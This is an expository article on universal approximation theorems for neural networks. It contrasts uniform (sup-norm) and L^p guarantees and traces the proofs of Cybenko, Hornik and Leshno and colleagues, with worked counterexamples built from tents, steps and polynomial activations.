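# Universal approximation theorems for neural networks: L^p and sup-norm guarantees and what they leave open

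## Networks, errors and what "universal" means

A universal approximation theorem describes which functions a family of neural networks can approximate. In the usual form, for any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs and any tolerance above zero, some network in the family agrees with the function to within that tolerance. George Cybenko's 1989 theorem, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) presents as one of the foundational versions, covers networks with a single layer of S-shaped units. Later theorems cover other units, network shapes and kinds of function. All of them establish that a suitable network exists but give no method for finding it, and in their basic form they do not specify its size.

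"To within that tolerance" can refer to the error averaged over all inputs or to the largest error at any single input. A network can have a small average error and still be badly wrong at some inputs, so a theorem that bounds the average error is weaker than one that bounds the largest error, even when the two are worded similarly.

### Feedforward networks

A feedforward network takes an input x, a list of d real numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, define it by a recursion. Each hidden layer computes

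new x = σ(Wx + b),

where W is a matrix of weights, b is a vector of biases, and the activation function σ acts on each coordinate separately. A last layer applies an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) without σ. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. Two common activation functions are the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which climbs smoothly from 0 to 1, and the ReLU, max(0, t), which is zero for negative t and rises with slope 1 after that. With one hidden layer of N neurons and a single output, the whole network is the sum

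g(x) = c + a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N).

The activation function has to be nonlinear. If σ left its input unchanged, two layers would give W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single affine map, and adding more layers would still give an affine map.

The width of a network is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, and its depth is the number of layers. Authors count layers differently, so a network with one hidden layer has depth one for Petersen and Zech but depth two in Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, which also counts the output layer. Saying "one hidden layer" avoids this ambiguity.

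### Measuring the error

Let f be the target function, g the network, and e = f − g the error, a function of the input. The size of e is measured over a fixed set K of inputs. K is nearly always compact, meaning closed and bounded, like the cube [0,1]^d. A continuous function on a compact set has a maximum, so the largest error is well defined when f and g are continuous.

That number is the sup norm of the error, the maximum of |e(x)| over x in K. Approximation in this norm is uniform approximation. The L^p norm, for a finite p of at least 1, is

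(∫ |e(x)|^p dx)^(1/p), with the integral taken over K.

On a set of volume 1, the L^1 norm of the error is the average absolute error, and the L^2 norm is the root-mean-square error. Larger values of p give more weight to large errors.

Some applications, such as solving a differential equation, need the network's derivatives to be accurate as well as its values. The C^1 norm of the error e is the sup norm of e plus the sup norms of its first partial derivatives. The Sobolev norm W^{1,p} uses L^p norms instead. A function can have small values and large derivatives. For example, sin(n²x)/n never exceeds 1/n in size, but its derivative reaches n. A network can therefore approximate a function uniformly well while its derivatives are far from the function's, so universality in a norm that includes derivatives needs its own proof.

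### Density, and the four parts of a theorem

A class of functions is dense in a larger space if its members can approximate every function in that space arbitrarily closely. The rational numbers are dense in the real numbers in the same sense. *Universal approximation results for neural networks with non-polynomial activation function* (2024) defines universality as the set of networks being dense in a given function space. Other classes of functions can be dense too. For example, Petersen and Zech recall that polynomials are dense in the continuous functions on any compact set, and much of the classical theory uses that fact as an intermediate step.

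A universality theorem states that for every target f in a class F, every compact set K and every ε > 0, some network g in a class N approximates f on K with error below ε in the chosen norm. Because the quantifiers come in this order, the network may depend on f, K and ε, and it may have to grow without limit as ε shrinks. *Abelian Neural Networks* (Abe, Maehara and Sato, 2021) defines the two main versions, calling a class sup-universal or L^p-universal according to the norm. Changing the network class, target class, input set or norm gives a different statement, which is sometimes false.

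Universality depends on the network class. With one hidden layer and σ(t) = t², every network is a polynomial of degree at most two, so increasing the width cannot make it approximate a cubic arbitrarily well. The same architecture is universal if σ is the ReLU.

Universality depends just as much on the target class. Uniform limits of continuous functions are continuous, so a class of continuous networks cannot be sup-universal for a target class that contains a function with a jump, though it can still be L^p-universal for that class. Shrinking the target class can also make sense. For example, theorems about invertible networks take only invertible maps as targets.

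The input set is easier to overlook. Networks cannot uniformly approximate every continuous function on the whole of space, although van Nuland (2023), in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*, calls the belief that they can a common misconception. Both sin x and e^x are counterexamples, unless the activation function is tailored to them. As x grows, a sigmoid network with one input levels off to some constant c while sin x keeps oscillating between −1 and 1, so the error is at least 1 somewhere far out. A ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line, so it does no better. The problem disappears on any bounded interval, such as [−10, 10].

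That leaves the norm.

### From the worst case to the average

In one direction the norms are easy to compare. Let M be the sup norm of e on K. Then |e(x)|^p is at most M^p at every point, so its integral over K is at most M^p times the volume of K. Taking p-th roots gives

L^p norm of e ≤ volume(K)^(1/p) × sup norm of e.

The factor that bounds the L^p error in terms of the uniform error is 1 on the unit cube. On [−1,1]^100 with p = 2 it is 2^50, about 10^15. A factor this large makes the bound a poor numerical estimate, but it doesn't affect universality, because one can ask for a uniform error smaller by that factor. So every sup-universal class is L^p-universal for the same targets.

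Networks that can uniformly approximate every continuous function on K can also approximate, in L^p, every function f with a finite L^p norm on K, including functions with jumps. For any ε > 0, some continuous function is within ε/2 of f in L^p. A network uniformly close enough to that continuous function is within ε/2 of it in L^p, and therefore within ε of f. Petersen and Zech state the result for ReLU, sigmoid and every other continuous non-polynomial activation function.

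The same argument works when some inputs are more likely than others. If μ is a probability distribution on K, the average of |e|^p under μ is at most M^p. *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm* (2022) uses this to extend a sup-norm bound to L^p(μ) for any μ on the cube. A sup-norm bound therefore bounds the average error under every distribution. An L^p(μ) bound concerns only μ, and Zhao notes that a network satisfying it may behave poorly in regions where μ has negligible probability.

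The inequality relies on K being bounded. The whole plane has infinite volume, so the inequality gives no bound there. van Nuland constructs a sequence of one-hidden-layer networks that converges uniformly on the plane to a function that tends to zero at infinity, although every network has an infinite L^p norm. Each neuron is constant along one direction of the plane, so its bumps are infinitely long ridges.

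### Tents and steps

In the other direction there is no such inequality. Three ReLU neurons are enough to see this. Fix a small δ > 0 and a point c, and put

T(x) = [σ(x − c + δ) − 2σ(x − c) + σ(x − c − δ)]/δ.

T is zero up to c − δ, where the first neuron switches on and T rises with slope 1/δ, reaching height 1 at c. The second neuron then changes the slope to −1/δ, and the third keeps T at zero from c + δ onwards. The graph is a tent of height 1 and half-width δ.

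A tent function with height 1 and base 2δ has sup norm 1 for every δ. Its L^1 norm is its area, δ, and in general its L^p norm is (2δ/(p + 1))^(1/p). For δ = 0.001, the L^1 norm is 0.001 and the L^2 norm is about 0.026. The norm rises with p, to about 0.42 at p = 10 and 0.90 at p = 100, but for each fixed finite p it still goes to zero as the tent narrows.

If a network on [0,1] is within 0.001 of its target everywhere, adding this tent to it gives a network with three more neurons and an average error of at most 0.002. But at the top of the tent, the new network's error is at least 0.999.

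Tents also show that universality does not carry over from L^p to the sup norm. The class of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks on [−1,1] whose output at 0 is exactly 0 is L^p-universal. To approximate a target, we can take an unrestricted ReLU network g close to it in L^p and subtract g(0) times a tent centred at 0 with height 1. The result vanishes at 0, and narrowing the tent makes the L^p change arbitrarily small. But the constant function 1 is continuous, and every network in the class misses it by 1 at the origin. This example is artificial, but some architectures in use have a restriction that does not limit approximation in L^p but severely limits it in the sup norm.

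With a step function, unlike the tent, the difficulty comes from the target. Let f be 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x > 0, on the interval [−1,1]. The two-neuron network [σ(x) − σ(x − δ)]/δ is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = δ and stays at 1 after that. It differs from f only between 0 and δ, and its L^p error is (δ/(p + 1))^(1/p), which goes to zero with δ. In the sup norm, however, every continuous function g has an error of at least 1/2. Just to the left of the origin, g is close to g(0) while f is 0; just to the right, g is still close to g(0) while f is 1. The error is therefore at least the larger of |g(0)| and |1 − g(0)|, which cannot both be below 1/2. The constant function 1/2 achieves this bound, so adding neurons cannot reduce the sup-norm error below that of a constant.

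Martinet and Bungert (2026), in *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks*, study the same collapse of two neurons into a step with the number of neurons held fixed. In L^p, a sequence of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks with at most N neurons can converge to a step, which is not a ReLU network of any size, while the weights grow without bound. They prove that if a sequence of these networks converges in W^{1,p} instead, its limit is also a ReLU network with at most N neurons.

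### What a bound on slope buys

A tent of height 1 and half-width 0.001 has slope 1,000. If the error function cannot be that steep, a high peak must have a broad base, which makes the integral larger. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A bound on L for the error function therefore gives some control over the sup-norm error when the L^p error is known.

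Nakano (2026), in *Convergence of kernel and neural-network methods for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations*, needs such a result for equations from optimal control, where training minimises a mean squared error but the theory of solutions requires a small error at every point. The proof is short, and it works for any p. Let M be the sup norm of e on a box in d dimensions, reached at a point x₀, and let E be its L^p norm. Within distance r = M/(2L) of x₀ the error can have dropped by at most M/2, so it is still at least M/2 there. Even if x₀ sits in a corner, the part of this ball inside the box has volume at least κr^d, with κ depending only on d, provided that r is no larger than 1 or the shortest side of the box. Hence

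E^p ≥ (M/2)^p × κ × (M/(2L))^d,

and solving for M gives

M ≤ C × L^(d/(d+p)) × E^(p/(p+d)), where C = 2κ^(−1/(p+d)).

The condition on r matters when L is small. For example, a nonzero constant error has L = 0, so the formula would wrongly give M = 0. When L is small, the error stays above M/2 on a piece of the box of fixed size, so M is at most a constant times E. Nakano's full inequality includes this multiple of E as an extra term.

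The tent shows that the exponents are right. It has L = 1/δ, so with d = 1 and p = 2 the product L^(1/3) × E^(2/3) equals (2/3)^(1/3), about 0.87, for every δ, because the growing slope exactly cancels the shrinking L^2 norm. The true sup norm is 1. The conversion is therefore useful only if L can be bounded. L is at most the Lipschitz constant of the target plus that of the network, and an L^p universality theorem does not bound the network's constant.

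Even with L under control, the exponent p/(p + d) deteriorates quickly as the number of inputs grows. For p = 2:

| Dimension d | Exponent of E | Factor from an L^2 error of 10^-6 | L^2 error needed for a factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1/6 | 0.1 | 10^-6 |
| 100 | 1/51 | 0.76 | 10^-51 |

In 100 dimensions, an L^2 error of one in a million contributes a factor of only about 0.76, and the constant C from Nakano's argument, about 38, more than cancels it. A sharper proof would not change much. For example, a cone of height 1/2 and slope 1 at the centre of the 100-dimensional unit cube has a Lipschitz constant of only 1, and its L^2 norm is about 10^-37 because a ball of radius 1/2 takes up almost none of the cube. A network could therefore be wrong by 1/2 at the centre even if its mean squared error were too small for anyone to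 measure.

The inequality can give a stronger bound if the inputs that matter fill only a thin part of the space. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) proves the L^2 version on a smooth surface of dimension m inside the cube, with exponent 2/(m + 2) regardless of the dimension of the surrounding space. With m = 5, an L^2 error of 10^-6 contributes a factor of about 0.02. The bound holds only for inputs on the surface.

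## The first theorems, 1988 to 1991

In the mid-1980s nobody had proved, in either norm, that networks of sigmoid units can approximate every continuous function. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had shown in 1969 that perceptrons, which have no hidden layer of adjustable units, can represent only a narrow class of functions, but left open whether more layers would help. By 1988 networks with hidden layers were succeeding on many applied problems. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether those successes reflected a general ability or were "merely flukes" due to selective reporting and a lucky choice of problems.

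Much of the debate was about classification. Richard Lippmann had asserted in 1987 that networks with two hidden layers can form any decision region (the set of inputs that a network assigns to one class). Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, calls this "only an intuitive assertion". The evidence for networks with one hidden layer was mostly examples. Wieland and Leighton had built one with a nonconvex decision region, and Huang and Lippmann had produced several complicated regions in simulations.

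Some advocates of neural networks appealed to an older theorem. In 1957 Andrei Kolmogorov had proved that every continuous function on the cube [0,1]^d has the exact form

f(x) = Σ_j χ_j(Σ_i ψ_ij(x_i)), with j from 1 to 2d + 1 and i from 1 to d,

where every χ_j and ψ_ij is a continuous function of one variable. Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed out in 1987 that this formula has the shape of a network with two hidden layers. But the functions χ_j depend on f, so the activation functions would have to change with every new target. In practice people fix a sigmoid and add neurons until the error is small enough, and Hornik and colleagues concluded that Kolmogorov's theorem could not explain why this worked.

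### The order of the results

In his first report, from March 1988, George Cybenko proved that two hidden layers are enough for universal approximation. In the technical report *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, dated May 1988, Funahashi (1988) derived a theorem for two hidden layers from Kolmogorov's formula. The journal article of the same title, whose theorem needs only one hidden layer, reached *Neural Networks* on 6 May 1988, ten days before the date on the technical report. Funahashi revised the article before it was accepted in September, so the stronger theorem was probably added then.

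Hornik and colleagues submitted their paper two days after that acceptance, on 16 September. Cybenko's *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function* (1989) followed on 21 October. According to Hornik and colleagues, Cybenko found the uniform approximation theorem independently, after their first report had appeared. They regret not having known of Funahashi's work in a note added in proof.

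All three papers prove uniform approximation with one hidden layer, but for different activation functions. Funahashi requires the function to be continuous, bounded, nonconstant and increasing. Cybenko requires it to be continuous and to tend to 0 at minus infinity and 1 at plus infinity, but it need not be monotone. Hornik and colleagues allow jumps but require the function to be nondecreasing, with the same limits as Cybenko's. They call this a squashing function.

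Funahashi started from a formula by Irie and Miyake that writes a function as an integral over all possible weights and biases, in effect a network with a continuum of neurons. The formula requires an activation function with a finite integral over the whole line, which a sigmoid doesn't have because it stays near 1 for all large inputs. But the difference of two shifted sigmoids is a bump with a finite integral. Funahashi put this bump into the formula, cut the integral off at a large radius, and replaced what remained with a finite sum in which each term is one bump, made from two neurons.

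### Cybenko's proof

Let S be the set of all one-hidden-layer networks with a given continuous sigmoid σ, regarded as functions on the cube. Sums and multiples of networks are again networks, so S is a linear subspace of the continuous functions. Cybenko assumes that S is not dense and derives a contradiction.

The first tool is the Hahn–Banach theorem. It implies that if S is not dense, some bounded linear functional L is zero on every network but not on every continuous function. A linear functional assigns each function a number, such as its value at a fixed point or its integral over the cube, and preserves sums and scalar multiples.

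By the Riesz representation theorem, L must be integration against a finite signed measure μ, so that L(h) = ∫ h dμ. One can picture μ as electric charge spread over the cube, positive in some places and negative in others, and L(h) as the total charge after weighting by h. Because L vanishes on every single neuron,

∫ σ(w·x + b) dμ(x) = 0 for every weight vector w and bias b,

although μ is not zero. Cybenko calls σ discriminatory if no nonzero μ satisfies all these equations.

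Some activation functions, such as σ(t) = t², are not discriminatory. With one input, every network with this activation computes a polynomial of degree at most two, and the sum −f(0) + 3f(1/3) − 3f(2/3) + f(1) is zero for every such polynomial f. For f(x) = x³ the sum is 2/9. The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 8, so changing f by at most ε everywhere changes the sum by at most 8ε. Every such network therefore differs from x³ by at least 1/36 somewhere on [0,1], however wide it is.

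For a sigmoid, Cybenko shows that μ has to be zero. Consider the neuron σ(λ(w·x + b) + c) and let λ grow. Its output tends to 1 on the half-space H where w·x + b is positive, to 0 where w·x + b is negative, and to σ(c) on the hyperplane P between them. The outputs stay bounded, so the integrals converge as well, and

μ(H) + σ(c) μ(P) = 0 for every c.

As c goes to minus infinity, σ(c) goes to 0, so μ(H) = 0. Then μ(P) = 0 too, and every half-space has net measure zero under μ.

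If μ were positive, it would have to be zero, since some half-space contains the whole cube. But μ can have both signs, so we must rule out the possibility that positive and negative charge cancel in every half-space. Subtracting one half-space from a parallel one shows that every slab between parallel hyperplanes also has net charge zero. The functions cos(w·x) and sin(w·x) are limits of linear combinations of indicator functions of such slabs, so their integrals against μ are zero for every w. These integrals make up the Fourier transform of μ, which is zero everywhere only if μ = 0. This contradicts the Hahn–Banach step, so S is dense.

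This argument supposes that no approximating network exists and derives a measure that cannot exist, so it doesn't give the weights or the number of neurons. Cybenko acknowledged this, and suspected that the great majority of problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms" because the number of terms needed in approximation theory tends to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Andrew Barron's 1993 bound was more encouraging, but only for a restricted class of target functions.

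### From products to sums

Hornik and colleagues used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, which generalises the density of polynomials. It concerns families of continuous functions on a compact set that are closed under sums, scalar multiples and products. Such a family is dense in the continuous functions, in the sup norm, if for every pair of distinct points some member takes different values at the two, and at every point some member is nonzero.

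One-hidden-layer sigmoid networks meet all of these conditions except closure under products, because the product of two sigmoids is not in general a sum of sigmoids. Hornik and colleagues therefore began with larger networks, in which the outputs of hidden units may be multiplied together before the final sum. These are dense for any continuous nonconstant activation function. To get rid of the multiplications, they took the activation to be the cosine and used the identity

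cos a cos b = ½ cos(a + b) + ½ cos(a − b).

If a and b are affine functions of x, so are a + b and a − b. Every product of cosine units is therefore a sum of cosine units, so ordinary one-hidden-layer cosine networks are dense. The remaining step is to build a cosine out of squashing functions. Each cosine unit depends on x only through one number, so this step involves functions of one variable on a bounded interval.

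Sutherland (2025), in *Universal Approximation*, gives a version with exponential units. The product of two units e^a and e^b is the single unit e^(a+b), so the Stone–Weierstrass theorem applies directly. The last step again approximates a function of one variable by sigmoids.

Hornik and colleagues inferred from their theorem that any failure in an application must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that the inputs do not determine. This is fair, although the network could need astronomically more units than it has. They also inferred that the successes were not flukes, but the theorem supports this less strongly. It does not explain why a network with fifty hidden units does well on some task, because it guarantees nothing about networks of that size.

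### A staircase in one dimension

With one input it is possible to write the network down. Sutherland does so for threshold units, whose activation function is 1 for t ≥ 0 and 0 for t < 0. Let g be a target on [0,1] with Lipschitz constant at most M, and let N be M/ε rounded up. Place thresholds at b₀ = 0, b₁ = ε/M, b₂ = 2ε/M and so on, up to b_(N−1), and attach to the unit that switches on at b_i the coefficient

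a₀ = g(0), and a_i = g(b_i) − g(b_(i−1)) for i ≥ 1.

Suppose b_k is the last threshold at or below x. The units that are on at x have coefficients a₀ to a_k, which sum to g(b_k) because the intermediate terms cancel. The network therefore outputs the target's value at b_k until the next threshold. Since x is at most ε/M beyond b_k, the target changes by at most M × ε/M = ε between b_k and x. The sup-norm error is therefore at most ε.

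For M = 10 and ε = 0.01 this takes 1,000 units, one every 0.001. Any staircase construction that works for every such target needs at least 500 steps. If g(x) = 10x, a flat step of width w is wrong by at least 5w at one of its ends, so an error of 0.01 requires steps no wider than 0.002. A single ReLU neuron represents this function exactly on [0,1]. Some other targets need far fewer steps because, as Sutherland notes, thresholds are unnecessary where the target is flat. If g rises from 0 to 1 at slope 10 and is constant elsewhere, about 100 thresholds on the rise are enough.

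Steep sigmoids can replace the threshold units. In the example with 1,000 units, the first term becomes the constant g(0), and each remaining unit becomes the logistic sigmoid σ(10,000(x − b_i)). At any x, only the two units with thresholds on either side of x are noticeably between 0 and 1, and they add at most another 0.01 to the error. All the others together add less than 0.001, so the total error stays below 0.021. The network's slope is much less accurate than its values. For g(x) = 10x, it swings between about 1 and 25 from one step to the next instead of staying at 10.

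Several of the early proofs use staircases like this one. Hornik and colleagues use a staircase to approximate a continuous squashing function by an arbitrary squashing function. Funahashi's 1988 report replaces each one-variable function in a refined form of Kolmogorov's formula with a smoothed staircase. The inner functions then form the first hidden layer and the outer functions form the second, which is why that theorem needs two hidden layers.

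The direct construction does not carry over to several inputs, because a single neuron is constant along hyperplanes and cannot switch on over just one small box. A network with two hidden layers can approximately do so. Sutherland sketches a ReLU network that identifies the box containing x and outputs a value that the target function takes in that box. With d inputs and boxes of side δ, the number of units grows like (1/δ)^d, and the construction gives a bound on the L^1 error but not on the largest error.

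The staircase does work in any dimension if the inputs are finitely many points. Hornik and colleagues choose a direction along which n distinct points have n different projections, sort the points by projection and place a step between neighbours. A network with n hidden units can then match any n prescribed values exactly. Between the points, its output need not be close to the function that produced those values.

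### Classification and the boundary

A rule that sorts inputs into k classes divides the cube into regions P₁, …, P_k. Its decision function f equals j on P_j and jumps wherever two regions meet, so the uniform theorem does not apply to it directly. Cybenko proves that for every ε > 0, some one-hidden-layer network G satisfies |G − f| < ε on a set D of volume at least 1 − ε. If ε is below 1/2, rounding G to the nearest whole number gives the correct class everywhere on D.

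The proof also uses Lusin's theorem, which gives a continuous function h that agrees with f except on a set of volume at most ε. A network that approximates h uniformly therefore approximates f uniformly on the set where h and f agree. Elsewhere the network is still close to h, but h may be far from f.

Some exceptional set is unavoidable for a continuous network. Where classes 1 and 2 meet, f jumps by 1, so, as with the step function, adding neurons cannot bring the largest error below 1/2. Rounding can still recover the right classes in special cases. For example, if one class is a half-space, a single sigmoid cut off at the right level reproduces it exactly. But if region 1 touches region 3, G has to pass through 2 between them, and rounding assigns a strip along the boundary to class 2. A separate output for each class, which Funahashi describes as the usual arrangement, avoids this error.

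Cybenko's theorem bounds the volume of the exceptional set but does not locate it. For a single closed region A, Cybenko also gives a construction that does. It uses the continuous function that is 1 on A, falls linearly with the distance from A, and reaches 0 at distance ε. A network approximates this function with an error of less than 1/2 everywhere, and x is assigned to A when the network's output is at least 1/2. Mistakes can then occur only at points outside A that are within ε of it.

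A thin collar can have more volume than the region it surrounds. A collar of width 0.004 around a ball of radius 0.4 in the 100-dimensional unit cube has about 1.7 times the volume of the ball, because 1.01^100 is about 2.7. If almost all the inputs of interest lie near the boundary, knowing where the errors are doesn't help much.

The problem disappears when there is a gap between the classes. Let V and W be disjoint compact sets, and let v and w be the distances from x to V and W. Sutherland uses the function (v − w)/(v + w), which is continuous and equals −1 on V and 1 on W. The sign of any network within 1/2 of this function classifies every point of V and W correctly, and a sup-norm guarantee ensures that such a network exists.

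These results are about approximating a region, and representing it exactly is harder. *On the decision regions of multilayer perceptrons* constructs decision regions that threshold networks can represent exactly with two hidden layers but not with one. This is consistent with Cybenko's theorem, which also has a version for threshold units, because a network with one hidden layer can make the misclassified volume of such a region as small as desired, but not zero.

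### Hornik's two theorems

For discontinuous sigmoids, such as thresholds, Cybenko proved density only in L^1. His original argument requires the networks to be continuous functions, and networks of threshold units are not, so he repeated it in the space of integrable functions. The weaker norm was a consequence of this method rather than a limit on the networks, because the staircase approximates its target uniformly, and Hornik and colleagues had already proved uniform approximation with threshold units for any number of inputs.

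In *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, Hornik (1991) used Cybenko's method to show that approximation in either the L^p norm or the sup norm requires only weak conditions on the activation function. Both theorems are about networks with one hidden layer.

| | Average error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function | Bounded and nonconstant | Bounded, nonconstant and continuous |
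| Inputs | All of R^d, under any finite measure | Any compact set |
| Targets | Every function with a finite L^p norm | Every continuous function |
| Conclusion | Density in L^p for every finite p ≥ 1 | Density in the sup norm |

The printed statement of the L^p theorem has "unbounded" where the abstract and the proof have "bounded". For a discontinuous activation, "nonconstant" must mean that the function does not equal a constant almost everywhere. For example, an activation that is 1 at t = 0 and 0 elsewhere is bounded and nonconstant, but every network built from it is constant on the cube outside a set of volume zero, so these networks are not dense in L^p.

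Neither theorem requires a sigmoid shape. Both apply to the sine and to sin(t)/t, which tends to 0 in both directions. Hornik obtains them by proving that every bounded nonconstant function is discriminatory in Cybenko's sense. As before, suppose all neurons integrate to zero against a signed measure μ. Hornik projects μ onto a line and smooths the result into an integrable function h. The activation function then integrates to zero against every shifted and rescaled copy of h. If h were not zero, combinations of these copies would approximate every integrable function whose integral is zero. An activation function that integrates to zero against all of those must be constant, which the theorem excludes. So h is zero for every line, and therefore μ is zero.

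The L^p theorem covers more activations, more targets and unbounded inputs, such as those with a Gaussian distribution, but its guarantee is weaker. No sigmoid network approximates sin x uniformly on the whole line, but some network comes as close as desired in L^2 under a Gaussian distribution. Inputs far from the origin are so rare under that distribution that a bounded error there hardly affects the average. The theorem also extends Cybenko's classification result to any input distribution. For every measurable target and every ε > 0, some network is within ε of the target on a compact set that contains all but a fraction ε of the inputs.

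Approximating a function's derivatives as well as its values requires a smoother activation. Hornik shows that if the activation is bounded and nonconstant and has continuous derivatives up to order m, networks can approximate a smooth target and its derivatives up to that order, uniformly on any compact set. The staircase of steep sigmoids approximated the target's values well but its slope poorly, so a network that approximates both well has to combine its neurons differently.

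Hornik concluded that universality comes from "the multilayer feedforward architecture itself" and not the particular activation function. The theorems show that the activation matters little for density. However, density does not distinguish networks from other methods, since polynomials are also dense, and Sutherland points out that decision trees can approximate any continuous function too.

Hornik left open whether uniform approximation requires a continuous activation. Boundedness was clearly unnecessary. The ReLU is unbounded, but the difference of two ReLU neurons, max(0, t) − max(0, t − 1), is bounded, continuous and nonconstant. By the uniform theorem, sums of such differences are dense on compact sets, and these sums are themselves ReLU networks. This construction does not work for polynomial activations such as t², and by 1993 other researchers had proved that polynomials are the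 only continuous activations for which uniform approximation fails.

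## Which activation functions and which domains, 1991 to 2026

Hornik's theorems of 1991 required a bounded activation function and, for uniform approximation, a continuous one. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) replaced these requirements with weaker ones in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*. The activation function σ must be bounded on every bounded interval, ignoring sets of measure zero, and the closure of its set of discontinuities must have measure zero. For such σ, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function uniformly on every compact set if and only if σ is not a polynomial. A σ that equals a polynomial almost everywhere counts as a polynomial.

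The ReLU and the threshold function meet the conditions. So does sin(1/t), although it has no limit at 0 from either side. The function 1/t does not, because it is unbounded near 0. Because σ may be discontinuous, the sup norm in the theorem ignores sets of measure zero. Leshno and colleagues point out that, for continuous σ, the result also follows from Laurent Schwartz's 1947 theory of mean-periodic functions.

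### Why polynomials fail

If σ is a polynomial of degree k, every neuron σ(w·x + b) is a polynomial in x of degree at most k, and so is every sum of neurons, no matter how many it includes.

The earlier finite-difference argument for the activation t² extends to polynomial activations of any degree k. It uses k + 2 points with spacing h along the first coordinate axis and sums a function's values there, weighted by binomial coefficients of alternating sign. This sum is zero for every polynomial of degree at most k and ±(k + 1)! h^(k+1) for the target x₁^(k+1). The absolute values of the coefficients add up to 2^(k+1), so every network with one hidden layer differs from the target by at least (k + 1)! (h/2)^(k+1) at one of the points. For k = 2 and h = 1/3, this gives the earlier bound of 1/36 for the target x³. With L hidden layers the degree can reach k^L, so for any fixed L the same argument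 applies with k^L in place of k.

### Monomials from neurons

The proof of the other direction begins by reducing the problem to one input. A ridge function is a function of the form f(a·x), which depends on x only through one linear combination of its coordinates. Sums of ridge functions can reproduce any polynomial in several variables. For example,

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

Polynomials are dense, and every polynomial is a sum of ridge functions f(a·x), so sums of ridge functions are dense too. If networks with one input can approximate each f, substituting a·x for the input gives networks that approximate each ridge function, and adding these networks together gives one that approximates the whole sum.

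Now suppose that σ has derivatives of every order. The difference quotient

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)]/h

is a network with two neurons. As h goes to 0 it converges, uniformly on any bounded interval, to the derivative with respect to the weight w, which is xσ′(wx + b). Differentiating k times gives x^k σ^(k)(wx + b), and setting w = 0 leaves x^k times the constant σ^(k)(b). If this constant were zero for every b, σ would be a polynomial of degree below k. Since it is not, some b gives a nonzero constant, and dividing by it yields x^k. Networks can therefore approximate every monomial and hence every polynomial, and by Weierstrass's theorem polynomials approximate every continuous function on a bounded interval.

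The softplus function, σ(t) = log(1 + e^t), is a smooth relative of the ReLU with σ″(0) = 1/4. The second difference with h = 0.1 gives the network

g(x) = 400σ(0.1x) − 800σ(0) + 400σ(−0.1x),

which is within 0.0005 of x² on [−1,1]. A smaller h makes it more accurate without adding neurons. Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, states the general fact: for smooth non-polynomial σ, r neurons can come arbitrarily close to any polynomial of degree below r. The accuracy comes at the expense of the weights. With h = 0.001 the output weights are 4 million and −8 million, and the network's output is a small difference between huge terms.

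The ReLU has a corner and the threshold function has a jump, so neither can be differentiated repeatedly. Leshno and colleagues first smooth such functions with a bump φ, a smooth function that is zero outside a bounded interval. The average

(σ∗φ)(x) = ∫ σ(x − y)φ(y) dy

has derivatives of every order. A finite sum that approximates this integral is a network whose neurons are shifted copies of σ. The regularity conditions make these sums converge uniformly: finitely many intervals of small total length cover the discontinuities in any bounded range, and because σ is bounded there, those intervals contribute little. If σ∗φ is not a polynomial for some φ, the differentiation argument applies to σ∗φ and the proof is complete.

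The remaining possibility is that σ∗φ is a polynomial for every φ. Baire's category theorem then gives a single bound on the degrees of all these polynomials, so σ itself equals a polynomial almost everywhere, contradicting the hypothesis on σ.

### Biases and directions

The theorem assumes that the biases can take any value. Without biases, sine networks are weighted sums of terms sin(wx), which all vanish at 0, so they differ from cos x by 1 there. Exponential networks don't need biases, because e^(wx+b) is a constant multiple of e^(wx).

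The weights need less freedom. Suppose that every weight vector must be a multiple of a vector in some set A. Leshno and colleagues prove that the networks remain universal exactly when no nonzero homogeneous polynomial (one whose terms all have the same degree) vanishes on all of A. If A contains only the two coordinate axes of the plane, the polynomial xy vanishes on it. The networks then have the form F(x,y) = p(x) + q(y), for which

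F(1,1) − F(1,−1) − F(−1,1) + F(−1,−1) = 0.

For the target function xy, this sum is 4, so every such network has an error of at least 1 at some corner of the square [−1,1]².

### The L^p version

Leshno and colleagues derive their L^p theorem from the uniform one. Let μ be a finite measure that has a density and is zero outside a compact set. Then, for every p with 1 ≤ p < ∞, one-hidden-layer networks are dense in L^p(μ) if and only if σ is not a polynomial. As before, a continuous function approximates the target in L^p, and a network approximates that function uniformly.

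If μ is not assumed to have a density, σ(t) = t can be enough. For example, when μ is concentrated on two points of the real line, an affine function can take any prescribed values at those points.

Hornik had allowed any finite measure on the whole space but required the activation to be bounded. An unbounded activation can make the error infinite when large inputs are too common. Under a Cauchy distribution, for example, the average output of the neuron max(0, x) is infinite. So a theorem for unbounded activations on unbounded domains needs a condition relating the growth of σ to the distribution of the inputs.

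### Derivatives

In 1990, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White showed that networks can approximate derivatives up to order m if σ has continuous derivatives up to some order l ≥ m and the absolute value of the l-th derivative has a finite, nonzero integral. The logistic sigmoid meets this condition with l = 1, since its derivative integrates to 1, but the sine fails it for every l because its derivatives oscillate without decaying. Hornik's 1991 theorem replaced the integral condition with boundedness, which allowed the sine.

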